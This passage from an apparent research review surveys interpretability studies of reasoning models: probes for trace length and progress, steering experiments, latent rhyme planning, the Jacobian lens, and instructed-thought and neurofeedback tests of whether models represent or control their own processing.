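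*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that most studies that predict the outcome of reasoning from activations do not control for question difficulty, which can also be read from activations. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that difficulty could still be read after controlling for topic and prompt length. *Fuel Gauge* (2026), which predicts trace length in models that handle both images and text, attributes its success to difficulty, since models write more on questions they tend to get wrong.

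*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes how hard a question is for people from how likely the model is to answer it correctly. A probe could read the model's chance of success before any reasoning. As models received larger reasoning budgets, the length of their output more closely followed how hard the questions were for people. If length mostly follows difficulty for people, an internal prediction of length need not contain anything about this model in particular.

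Researchers could separate length from difficulty by asking the same question with different length instructions. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to meet a length stated in its prompt, so the experiment is practicable. Suppose such a model answers one question in about 500 tokens when told to and in about 2,000 when told to. Four possible signals would then behave differently:

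| What the signal represents | Before reasoning (500 / 2,000) | At token 400 (500 / 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | Same / same | Same / same |
| Planned length | 500 / 2,000 | 500 / 2,000 |
| Tokens written so far | 0 / 0 | 400 / 400 |
| Progress through the trace | 0% / 0% | 80% / 20% |

The experiment should also include hard questions with short limits and easy questions with long limits. If a probe trained on ordinary questions had learned difficulty instead of reasoning length, it would get both kinds wrong. The instructions would have to vary in wording, and some should give no number, because otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting the number in the prompt.

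Du and colleagues ran roughly half of this experiment. They gave general and reasoning models grade-school maths questions, asking each question once with an instruction to reason at length and once with an instruction to be brief. They then subtracted the activations at the end of the "brief" prompt from those at the end of the "at length" prompt. Both prompts contain the same question, so its difficulty cancels out. From the middle layers onwards, the differences were nearly parallel across questions, at least after the researchers reduced the activations to their main dimensions. Steering the models along the average difference changed the length of their reasoning.

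This is good evidence that models contain a direction that affects reasoning length and doesn't simply represent difficulty. But the direction may represent an instruction to be brief, since the prompts differed in that instruction. Du and colleagues did not compare it with the direction that Sheng and colleagues found. A high cosine similarity between the two would suggest that the earlier direction is related to length after all.

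Other studies cover different parts of the experiment. *LARFT* (2026) trained models to follow length instructions and found that activations at the first token predicted the length of the response, but only from about the tenth layer onward. Here too, the information behind the prediction may have come from the instruction. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) varied the effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on the same 160 problems. The number of tokens correlated with people's response times at both low effort (0.34) and high effort (0.30), so difficulty still influenced length when the setting changed. That comparison did not involve activations.

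Sheng and colleagues altered 100 everyday questions using an attack known to make models reason at needless length without reducing accuracy, and their probe predicted longer traces for the altered versions. This is weak evidence that the probe doesn't detect difficulty alone, but the altered questions are also worded differently, and the probe may have responded to whatever made them look like more work. None of these studies varies difficulty and instructed length independently while reading the activations, so we still don't know which of the two the original probe detects.

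### Progress through a trace

A progress signal has a better claim to be about the reasoning, because a question's difficulty stays the same while the model works through it. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, looked for one in two models trained on R1's traces, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They labelled each token with its relative position,

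*p* = *j*/*N*

where *j* is the token's place in the trace and *N* is the length of the whole trace. The 250th token of a 1,000-token trace gets 0.25. When the model writes that token, *N* does not exist yet, so activations that predict *p* must carry some information about how much is still to come.

A linear probe, *p̂* = *θ·h*, predicted the position in the reasoning with little error on new maths problems, and a more complex network given the same activations did no better. The predictions drove a progress bar for users.

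However, a person reading the trace could also guess roughly how far along it is, because traces often open by restating the problem and end with a phrase such as "So, the answer is". Eisenstadt and colleagues did not compare their probe with a predictor that sees only the text, so the activations may represent only what stage the text has reached. A model could represent that equally well when reading a student's solution.

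One of their checks resembles the experiment with length instructions. They asked how many three-digit numbers one can form from the digits 1 to 9 without repeats, using four versions of the instruction that ranged from "Think carefully and slowly" to "Think quickly". The predictions still worked in all four versions, even though the question was equally difficult in each. This is encouraging, but they tested only one question, and quick and slow traces may open and close with similar phrases.

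The predictions sometimes fell partway through a trace. On one counting problem, predicted progress dropped at token 665, where the model already had an answer but began solving the problem again by another method. Across the dataset, "wait", "hmm" and "again" tended to lower the prediction, while "right", "so" and "okay" tended to raise it.

Relative position never goes backwards, so by the researchers' definition these drops are mistakes. They would make sense if the signal represented how much work remains, since a decision to recheck adds work. The word "wait" would then have some internal basis, because it would coincide with a revised estimate of the model's own reasoning. Alternatively, "wait" may be rare near the end of a trace, and the probe may have learned to associate it with earlier positions. The drops look like the misrepresentation that the error test requires, but the mistake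 may be the probe's. To attribute it to the model, we would need to see the model act on the wrong estimate.

Position in the text is also a poor measure of progress on the problem. *DyCon* (2026) found that in a typical QwQ-32B trace, the correct answer first appeared about a third of the way through, so a model could have nothing left to solve with two thirds of its text still to come. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines progress as movement toward solving the problem. Another language model judges whether each possible next step advances the solution, and the researchers use those judgements to compute many steering directions for different situations. Steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 63.3% to 70.0%, but the judgements came from the other model and are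 not Qwen3-4B's own estimate of its progress.

### Speeding up the reasoning

Eisenstadt and colleagues also tested whether the models use the progress signal, by adding a multiple of *θ* to the activations to indicate that the reasoning was further along. With a limit of 512 tokens, this raised the Qwen model's correct answers on 420 maths problems from 36 to 100. With 2,048 tokens, the Qwen model's correct answers rose only from 278 to 284, and the Llama model's fell from 112 to 102, so most of the benefit came from reaching an answer before the cut-off. Telling the Qwen model to be concise produced fewer correct answers than adding *θ* at 512 tokens (53), but more at 2,048 (316).

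Steering removed many self-directing phrases along with the extra text. Without steering, the Qwen model used 1,872 tokens to compute the ninth Fibonacci number, including "Let me double-check my calculations" and a second derivation by a different formula. With steering, it listed the numbers, gave 34 as the answer and stopped after 293 tokens.

Eisenstadt and colleagues take these results as support for their view that the progress signal actively controls reasoning. The place where they intervened makes this doubtful. They changed only the final layer, after the last point at which one position can draw on another, so as to leave the model's stored activations alone. From there, the model essentially just multiplies its activations by a matrix *W* to get the logits:

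*W*(*h* + α*θ*) = *Wh* + α*Wθ*

The second term is the same at every position and for every input, apart from a rescaling step that many models include, so the steering amounts to adding a fixed bonus or penalty to the score of each token in the vocabulary. This resembles a gentler version of NoWait, which banned "wait" and similar words, and it could shorten traces even if the model did not use its own progress estimate. A stronger test would briefly alter the estimate in an earlier layer and check whether the model finishes reasoning sooner afterwards.

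### Controllers outside the model

Engineers can also leave the reasoning model unchanged and have a separate program decide how long it should continue. Budget forcing is a crude example, since it stops the model from ending its trace a set number of times. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model as a controller that makes the decision case by case. When the reasoning model pauses at a paragraph break, the controller reads the problem and the trace so far, then either lets the reasoning continue or adds a short prompt telling the model to be quicker, skip unnecessary steps or conclude.

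The controller learned by reinforcement learning from the final outcome. A wrong answer earned −1. A correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for brevity, which depended on the lengths *L* of the correct attempts at the same problem:

reward = 1 + 0.5 × (*L*_max − *L*) / (*L*_max − *L*_min)

Correct attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens would receive rewards of 1.5, 1.25 and 1. An incorrect attempt receives no reward for being short, so the controller isn't rewarded for stopping the reasoning early if that makes the answer wrong.

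On four sets of maths and science problems, the controller raised the average accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 53.3% to 59.0% and cut its output by 47%. Instructions to conclude made up 15% of the controller's decisions on the easiest maths problems and 5% on the hardest. The controller also worked, without further training, on models not used in its training. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1% with 54% less text, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy stayed almost the same with 46% less.

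Wen and colleagues call this metacognitive control, and the two models together do monitor and regulate reasoning. But this is not evidence that the reasoning model has a self-model, because its parameters stay fixed and it only receives instructions, much as it would from a user. The controller cannot access the reasoning model's activations, so all its information about the reasoning comes from the text. Because the same controller works on several different models, what it has learned applies to reasoning traces in general and would fail the ownership test. If anything, the large savings suggest that the reasoning models regulate themselves poorly without a controller.

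A reasoning model and its external controller could arguably count as one system, since a brain could also keep its model of attention in a separate part. But the reasoning model writes phrases like "wait" whether or not a controller is attached. External controllers are also a useful comparison for internal signals. If a small model can judge from the text when to stop, then a reasoning model that stops at the right time does not thereby show that it has private information about its own reasoning.

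*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a less clear-cut case, in which a language model directs long projects. The model writes an assessment of the work so far, such as a note that one step of a proof remains unchecked. It then proposes next steps, weighs the resources they would need and assigns them to other model calls. With GPT-5.5, this procedure scored 71.5% on a test of rebuilding programs, compared with 63.7% when the model chose each action in a single call. The assessment represents the system's own work, and the system uses it to direct that work. But the researchers designed the procedure to require it, and the model reads it back as text, so the assessment gives no reason to think that a model keeps anything similar in its activations when it reasons without such a procedure.

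## Planning ahead without saying so

Models can plan what they will write as well as how long they will reason, and they may do so without mentioning the plan. Much of the evidence comes from rhyming poems, because it is easier to end a line on a rhyme if you choose the rhyming word early and build towards it.

### What counts as planning

A model plans a later output if it represents that output internally in advance and the representation shapes the steps leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide this into two conditions. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write earlier text that the word or concept will fit into.

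For example, a model about to call someone "an accountant" has to write "an" before "accountant". If a state representing "accountant" makes "an" more likely, both conditions hold. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that state may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would still have written "is", so there is no backward planning.

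Predicting a later word from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model planned it. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of the later numbers, although the task requires no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models of five sizes on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected continuation is "an accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The researchers found features for the planned word, which are directions in a model's computations that each tend to stand for one concept. Suppressing these features made a correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold made "an" much more likely where a model had wrongly written "a". The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers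 held the model's other features fixed, so the planned-word features seem to have worked mainly through others, such as one for choosing between "a" and "an".

### "Rabbit" and "habit"

That plan covers only a word or two. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported a longer one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

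When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words "like a starving" disappeared too, though they should have stayed if Haiku had chosen its rhyme only at the end of the line. When the researchers inserted a direction for "green", Haiku ended the line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme.

This is good evidence of forward and backward planning, but it comes from a few examples in one model that outside researchers cannot inspect. Later studies therefore looked for the same kind of planning in open models.

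### Tests on open models

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set two criteria for planning. First, a feature must promote a word that the model writes later, which they checked with the logit lens. Second, subtracting the feature early on must change the next token and at least one more token before the later word, and must keep that word out of the text. If a feature promotes a later word but has an effect only immediately before the word appears, they call it improvisation.

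They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of its features met both criteria, so a model can evidently produce a decent rhyme without planning it. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, where the model seemed to combine cues about sound with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab".

The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. Asked to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, it sorted the digits, and a feature promoting "sort" was active before it wrote the first word of the solution. With that feature suppressed, the model began a different program, never sorted the digits and failed the tests. Two of the other examples are less convincing because the earliest feature was in the model's first layer, at the words "sorted" and "find". Activations in that layer contain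 little information beyond the current word, so suppressing the feature may have interfered with how the model read the word rather than removed a plan.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model towards a new rhyme, they subtracted its average activation on first lines with the original rhyme sound from its average on first lines with the new one. They then added 1.5 times this difference at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering.

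To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that models had written for rhyming couplets, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the final word again. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models with at least about 1 billion parameters.

That conclusion seems too strong. A line about birds may lead to "sing" because of its subject, without any plan to rhyme with "wing". Steering at the last word of the first line is also ambiguous, because it may change the model's information about how that line ended, as replacing "wing" with "night" would. The model would then rhyme with "night" whether it chose its rhyme immediately or at the last moment. The change from "where true joy will" to "bathed in a golden" is better evidence, although some of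 the change could come from the related meanings of "-ight" words such as "night" and "light".

Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in couplets. They steered models towards a new rhyme by weakening the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthening those for the new one. The larger Qwen3 models then produced the new rhyme up to 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhyming without steering. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but these changes did not prepare for it, since a steered model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the changed words than after the original ones.

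These models seem to compute the rhyme mostly late in the line. Features that detect the approaching end of the line become active, and the model then uses the end of the first line to determine the rhyming sound. Some features in the larger models did indicate planning for short phrases, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night", but these appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

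### Readable at the line break, but not used there

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether models use the rhyme information that researchers can read from them. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at different positions. The rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicting a word that far ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. In couplets, the probe at the line break did far better than such guesses, and in the largest model of each family it also clearly outperformed a probe at the next position. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. Taken alone, the probe results suggest that large models store a plan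 at the line break.

Ma and Rui then tested this by patching, which replaces a model's activations at one position with those from a run on a different text. For example, the original first line might end in "doom" and the replacement activations might come from the same line ending in "dread". If the model uses what is stored at that position, its second line should now rhyme with "dread". The table shows how often the rhyme changed this way when they replaced the activations at every layer.

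| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on information at the line break. Around the 30th of its 62 layers, it copied the rhyme information from the last word to the line break, largely through five attention heads, the components that move information between positions. The other models kept using the last word, even though a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. These figures come from only five pairs of first lines, with 20 samples each, but steering on a larger set of lines led to the same conclusion.

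This does not prove that the other models fail to plan, since they might use the word "doom" as soon as they begin the second line and choose their words accordingly. It also does not fully establish planning in Gemma-3-27B, because Ma and Rui measured which rhyme the model produced, not whether the words before it changed to fit. The experiment does show that a successful probe is not enough to infer a plan.

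Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why planning might be rare. During pretraining, the model always continues from the correct text, so it gets "an" from the training data even when it would have written "a". It never has to finish a sentence that it set up badly. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output, so poor preparation hurts its results. If they are right, reasoning models may plan more than the models in these studies, but nobody has shown this with couplets.

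### The Jacobian lens

To use a probe or a steering vector, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that avoids this. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an internal state makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

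The method measures how small changes to a model's activations affect what comes out at the end. For each layer ℓ, it computes

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t

Here *h*_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *h*_final,t′ for the final-layer activations at position *t*′, which is either *t* or a later position. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table whose entries each give the rate at which one number in the final-layer activations changes as one number in the layer-ℓ activations changes. The researchers average these tables over positions and over 1,000 texts.

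To read an activation, they multiply it by *J*_ℓ and then by *W*, the matrix that gives the model's logits:

word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*))

"Norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's description of the activation. Without *J*_ℓ, this would be the logit lens, which assumes that middle layers encode words the same way the final layer does.

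Averaging separates a state's general tendency from its effects in a particular context. Suppose slightly strengthening one state raises the score of "light" by 3 in a poem about dawn, by 1 in a lamp manual and by 2 in a physics question. The average is 2, so the lens associates that state with "light". If strengthening another state raises the score by 3 in the poem and lowers it by 3 in the manual, the average over those two texts is zero, and the lens shows no association.

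When Claude read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether Claude used this state, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant". Each token has its own J-lens direction, so they measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

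Swaps on 50 questions of this kind produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the model first represents the spider and then works out the number of legs, and that the "spider" direction didn't work only because it already contained some of the answer.

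### Swapping a rhyme and swapping a choice

Gurnee and colleagues used the same procedure on a couplet. Given "The soldier marched into the night", Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The change to "morning" matters more than the change to "light", because "morning" comes before the rhyming word and suits the new rhyme.

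This result, from a different method and a newer model, agrees with the earlier one for "rabbit". But it is one example, and the word that changed is right next to the rhyme. "Morning" and "light" are also closely associated, so adding "light" to the activations might raise the probability of "morning" directly, without the model working back from the planned ending. Hanna and Ameisen checked for a similar shortcut from "accountant" to "an" by holding the other features fixed, and the same check would be useful here.

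In another swap experiment, the researchers showed Claude a history of choices between A and B that ended with A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked Claude to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with a single letter. At the full stop that ended the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy case and "switch" and "change" in the sad case. The prompt had mentioned both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present. Swapping the internal states at the full stop between the two cases reversed both choices, so Claude answered B in the happy case and A in the sad case.

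This result is harder to explain by association, since neither "repeat" nor "switch" is particularly connected with the letter A. To get from "switch" to B, the model has to combine the strategy with its previous choice. The model therefore seems to use the state at the full stop as an intermediate step in choosing its answer.

### How far to trust the lens

The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives "photoperiodism" as an example of a word that a model may split into several tokens. Many ideas have no word of their own. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the lens produces an unstructured list. For example, it might show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them.

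That seriously limits the search for a self-model, because a list cannot show the relation between self and goal that Metzinger's account requires. The lens might list "I", "focus" and "units" both for a model that represents itself as turning to the units and for one that is only about to write "let me focus on the units".

The lens also works in only some of the model's layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and gave only the next word in the last few. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to detect what is there.

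Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, argue that the lens fails there partly because a single averaged matrix is a poor approximation of the large amount of computation still to come. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the influence the lens averages over. These are mainly pairs of nearby positions, along with a few positions that affect or draw on many others. Using only the most influential 10–20% of positions made the lens considerably better at finding the right intermediate concepts. If the standard lens mainly reflects words that are about to appear, it may miss plans that reach further ahead.

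Averaging can also hide important states. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens's response to a direction is the product of three quantities:

response = size of effect × steadiness across positions × consistency across contexts

Steadiness and consistency both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one direction has an effect of size 2 and scores 0.9 on both. Its response is 2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.6. A second direction with an effect of size 10 and the same steadiness, but a consistency of only 0.1, has a response of 10 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.9. The lens would give more weight to the first direction, even though its effect is smaller.

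A state meaning "go back over the last step" could easily lead to different words in different problems, such as words about a carried digit in one and a minus sign in another. It might still show up as "again" or "check", but if it did not, we could not conclude that the model lacked the state.

At Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also worked on *What's the Plan?*, reviewed the J-lens research in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives imperfect access to it. He found the choice between "repeat" and "switch" particularly convincing, and he sees no good alternative explanation for that result or for the couplet. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, so he recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming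 them.

Nanda and two junior colleagues also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from only 25 short texts and reproduced several of the main findings, including the multilingual ones and a weak effect of swaps on the model's reports. They failed to reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results. Nanda thinks this may be due to their own mistakes or to the weaker model. In questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. He suspects that these questions were too easy and that pairs such as "France" and "Paris" were too closely related to separate. These results give the general method some independent support, but they do not extend the couplet result beyond Claude.

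The J-lens did badly on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than Claude. The logit lens recovered the model's own next word better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest version, and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. The J-lens was also worse at predicting words up to five tokens ahead, which should have been its strength. Refitting it on more text did not help. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and a model that small may have few unspoken intermediate steps to find, so the result is weak evidence about whether the J-lens works on Claude. But it shows that researchers need to check the J-lens on each model before relying on it.

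### Planning a poem and planning how to think

Claude Haiku's couplets show that a model can control its future output without writing any self-directing phrase. The planned word "rabbit" was active internally, and changing it changed the line, though Haiku never wrote "let me end on 'rabbit'". Even if many phrases in reasoning traces do work as instructions, a model whose trace contains no "let me focus" may still be directing its work towards something.

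But control of this kind requires very little self-representation. "Rabbit" and "fight" are words in a poem, and the model need not represent either one as its plan, or represent itself as having a plan. Hanna and Ameisen noticed that the planning features they found seem to represent just the planned word, and are not specific to planning. In Metzinger's terms, the model represents a goal but not a self or a relation between the two. These states pass the use test but fail the process test, because they are about the text, not the model's work on it.

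*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary on the J-lens research, similarly separates global availability from self-monitoring. A system has global availability if it can select information and use it flexibly, and self-monitoring if it gathers information about itself and includes it in its reasoning. A planned rhyme is an example of global availability only. The lens has also shown some possible signs of self-monitoring, especially when Claude tries to hold a thought or suppress one on request.

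"Switch" comes closer to a self-model than "fight" does, because it relates the model's next move to what it did before. But it may represent a rule for choosing the next letter that would also apply if Claude were predicting another player's move. The experimenters also told Claude to consider the two strategies, so the experiment does not show that models form such states without being asked.

Planning text is harder to distinguish from planning thought in a reasoning trace, because the model does part of its thinking by writing. Gemma's early "sort" feature was a plan for a word in a program, but it also determined how the model would solve the problem. Similarly, a reasoning model that plans to write about the units before the tens has also planned the order of its calculation. But its internal state might represent only that "the units come next in this solution", which would fail the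 ownership test if a student's solution produced the same state.

Writing out reasoning may also reduce a model's need for hidden plans. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a band of layers and tested Claude on school maths problems. Its accuracy fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. They suggest that the written steps replaced some of what the model would otherwise have held internally. If so, researchers may find fewer internal plans when a model writes out its reasoning than when it gives a short answer, because the written reasoning can contain the plan.

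The closest candidate so far for a plan about how to think comes from Nanda's work with Qwen. Chinese packs more meaning into a single token, so the lens can show more complex concepts in that model. On ambiguous sentences such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it showed tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Qwen normally explained the pun on "beat", but when the researchers steered against these tokens, it could miss the joke and praise eggs as a healthy breakfast. Nanda's best guess is that the tokens represent a procedure the model has decided to run to work out what kind of sentence it is reading.

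If that is right, the state concerns the model's own processing in a way that "fight" does not. But the evidence is preliminary. The researchers used only two prompts for each kind of task and chose the published examples by hand. Removing the directions had little effect, unlike steering strongly against them. The tokens may also represent only that the sentence is confusing, which is a fact about the sentence. Giving Qwen the same ambiguous sentence with different tasks, such as explaining it or counting its letters, could separate these possibilities. A state that represents the sentence's ambiguity should be active in both cases, while a plan to interpret the sentence should be active mainly when the task requires interpretation.

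## Telling a model what to think about

Researchers can also tell a model to think about one thing while it writes about another, then look for that thought in its activations. Because the text is about something else, the thought is unlikely to be just a plan for the next few words.

### Copying a sentence while thinking about aquariums

Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence to write out and told them to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while they wrote it. In another version of the prompt, Lindsey told them not to think about the word. For each word, Lindsey computed a direction from a model's activations when it was about to talk about that subject. Lindsey then measured the strength of the thought as the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations at each token of the copied sentence, using directions for other unrelated words as a baseline.

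All the models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In Opus 4.1, the similarity rose sharply at some tokens but not others, with no obvious pattern. Most models also represented the word above the baseline when told not to think about it.

The gap between the two instructions was typically larger in older and less capable models, which is odd if the gap measures skill at controlling thoughts. Activations in the final layer, which determine the next token, may partly explain this. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above the baseline in that layer. Lindsey calls this a "motor impulse", as if the models were close to writing "aquariums". In Opus 4.1, the representation had faded to the baseline by the final layer, so the thought had practically no effect on the text.

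In Opus 4.1, offering a reward ("If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded") produced results very similar to giving an instruction. Lindsey also tried prompts that mentioned the word without asking for anything, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent, as it was when the prompt promised a reward or a punishment if the user thought about the word. The effect therefore depended on whose thinking the prompt was about, and not only on whether it mentioned aquariums favourably.

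But following such an instruction doesn't require a self-model. Lindsey notes it may not require any introspective awareness, and suggests the model uses much the same mechanisms as when someone asks it to talk about a subject. The concept of aquariums could be active because of the prompt, without the model representing itself as thinking about aquariums.

### Learning to change a score

In neurofeedback, people watch a display driven by their own brain activity and try to change what it shows. For example, someone looking at pictures of spiders might try to lower a fear score. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method for models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

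They showed a model a series of sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1. The label recorded whether the model's own activations for that sentence were low or high along a chosen direction. They then told the model to imitate one of the labels in a new sentence, and measured whether its activations moved the right way. Their measure was Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *s*

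Here *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average activations along the direction when the model imitates label 1 and label 0, and *s* is the average spread within the two groups. Averages of 3 and 1 with a spread of 2 give a *d* of 1.

The models could shift their activations in the right direction, and the shift grew with more examples. The effect was largest for the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. Directions without a clear meaning were harder to control, especially if the activations normally varied little along them. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their internal activity. Even that control was imprecise, because for the directions along which activations varied most, prompts aimed at a different direction usually had a larger effect than prompts aimed at the direction itself.

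The main weakness is that the model wrote the new sentence itself. If it noticed that label 1 went with kind acts, it could write about helping a neighbour, and its activations would shift because of the sentence's content. Ji-An and colleagues also ran a version in which they supplied the sentence. Lindsey objects that even in that version, the model may have been preparing to write something like the examples, and grants that the aquarium experiment has a similar limitation.

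*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) removed these clues. The models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximize a score from 0 to 100 that they received after each turn. A probe computed the score from the models' activations, for example from how positive the sentence's sentiment appeared to be in them, but the models were not told this. Depending on the condition, the score rewarded positive sentiment, rewarded negative sentiment or was random.

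In the middle layer, the probe's reading became more positive over time in all three conditions, so a large part of the change did not depend on the feedback. Across four models and three sets of sentences, some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. These results weaken the case that the earlier models had learned to control their activations by monitoring them.

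This is weaker evidence against control in general, because the models also had to discover what they were supposed to control. They had to work out from 50 numbers which of many possible directions mattered, whereas Lindsey told the models what to think about. The probes were also only 73% accurate on average, so a model that guessed correctly and thought of something cheerful might not have raised its score much.

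*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) describes three ways a score could rise. The conversation may reveal which sentences score well, the model may choose sentences by consulting its own activations, or it may change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. The third is closest to what "let me focus" describes. If another model writes the sentences, the model being tested cannot raise its score by choosing them.

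There is also some causal evidence about monitoring. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that altering the internal states of Gemma and Llama models changed the labels they gave accordingly, which means the labels depended on those states. But altering a state may also change how a model understands the sentence, so the model could still have been labelling the sentence rather than its own state.

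### Oranges and silent arithmetic

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeated the copying task with the J-lens, which lists the words an internal state makes a model more likely to say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", "orange" topped the list in a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. The list also contained "thinking", "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused", mostly in earlier layers than "orange".

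These words for the mental act are the most interesting part of the finding. "Orange" is about fruit, just as a planned rhyme is about a poem, but "focused" could be about what Claude is doing. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to an attention schema and suggest that Claude may represent that it is performing a mental operation before it represents the result.

However, the prompt included an instruction to concentrate, so "focused" and "thinking" may only restate the task. A model that represented the prompt as a request for mental imagery would probably produce the same list. Gurnee and colleagues report that such words are not typical of J-lens readouts. The lens also doesn't show whether "focused" describes Claude, the user's request or people in general who concentrate.

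In another version, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same position, the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The prompt contained neither "nine" nor "seven", so Claude must have done some of the calculation internally. When Claude had to count the characters in each line of a text, the lens showed "forty" at the end of a 40-character line, along with nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

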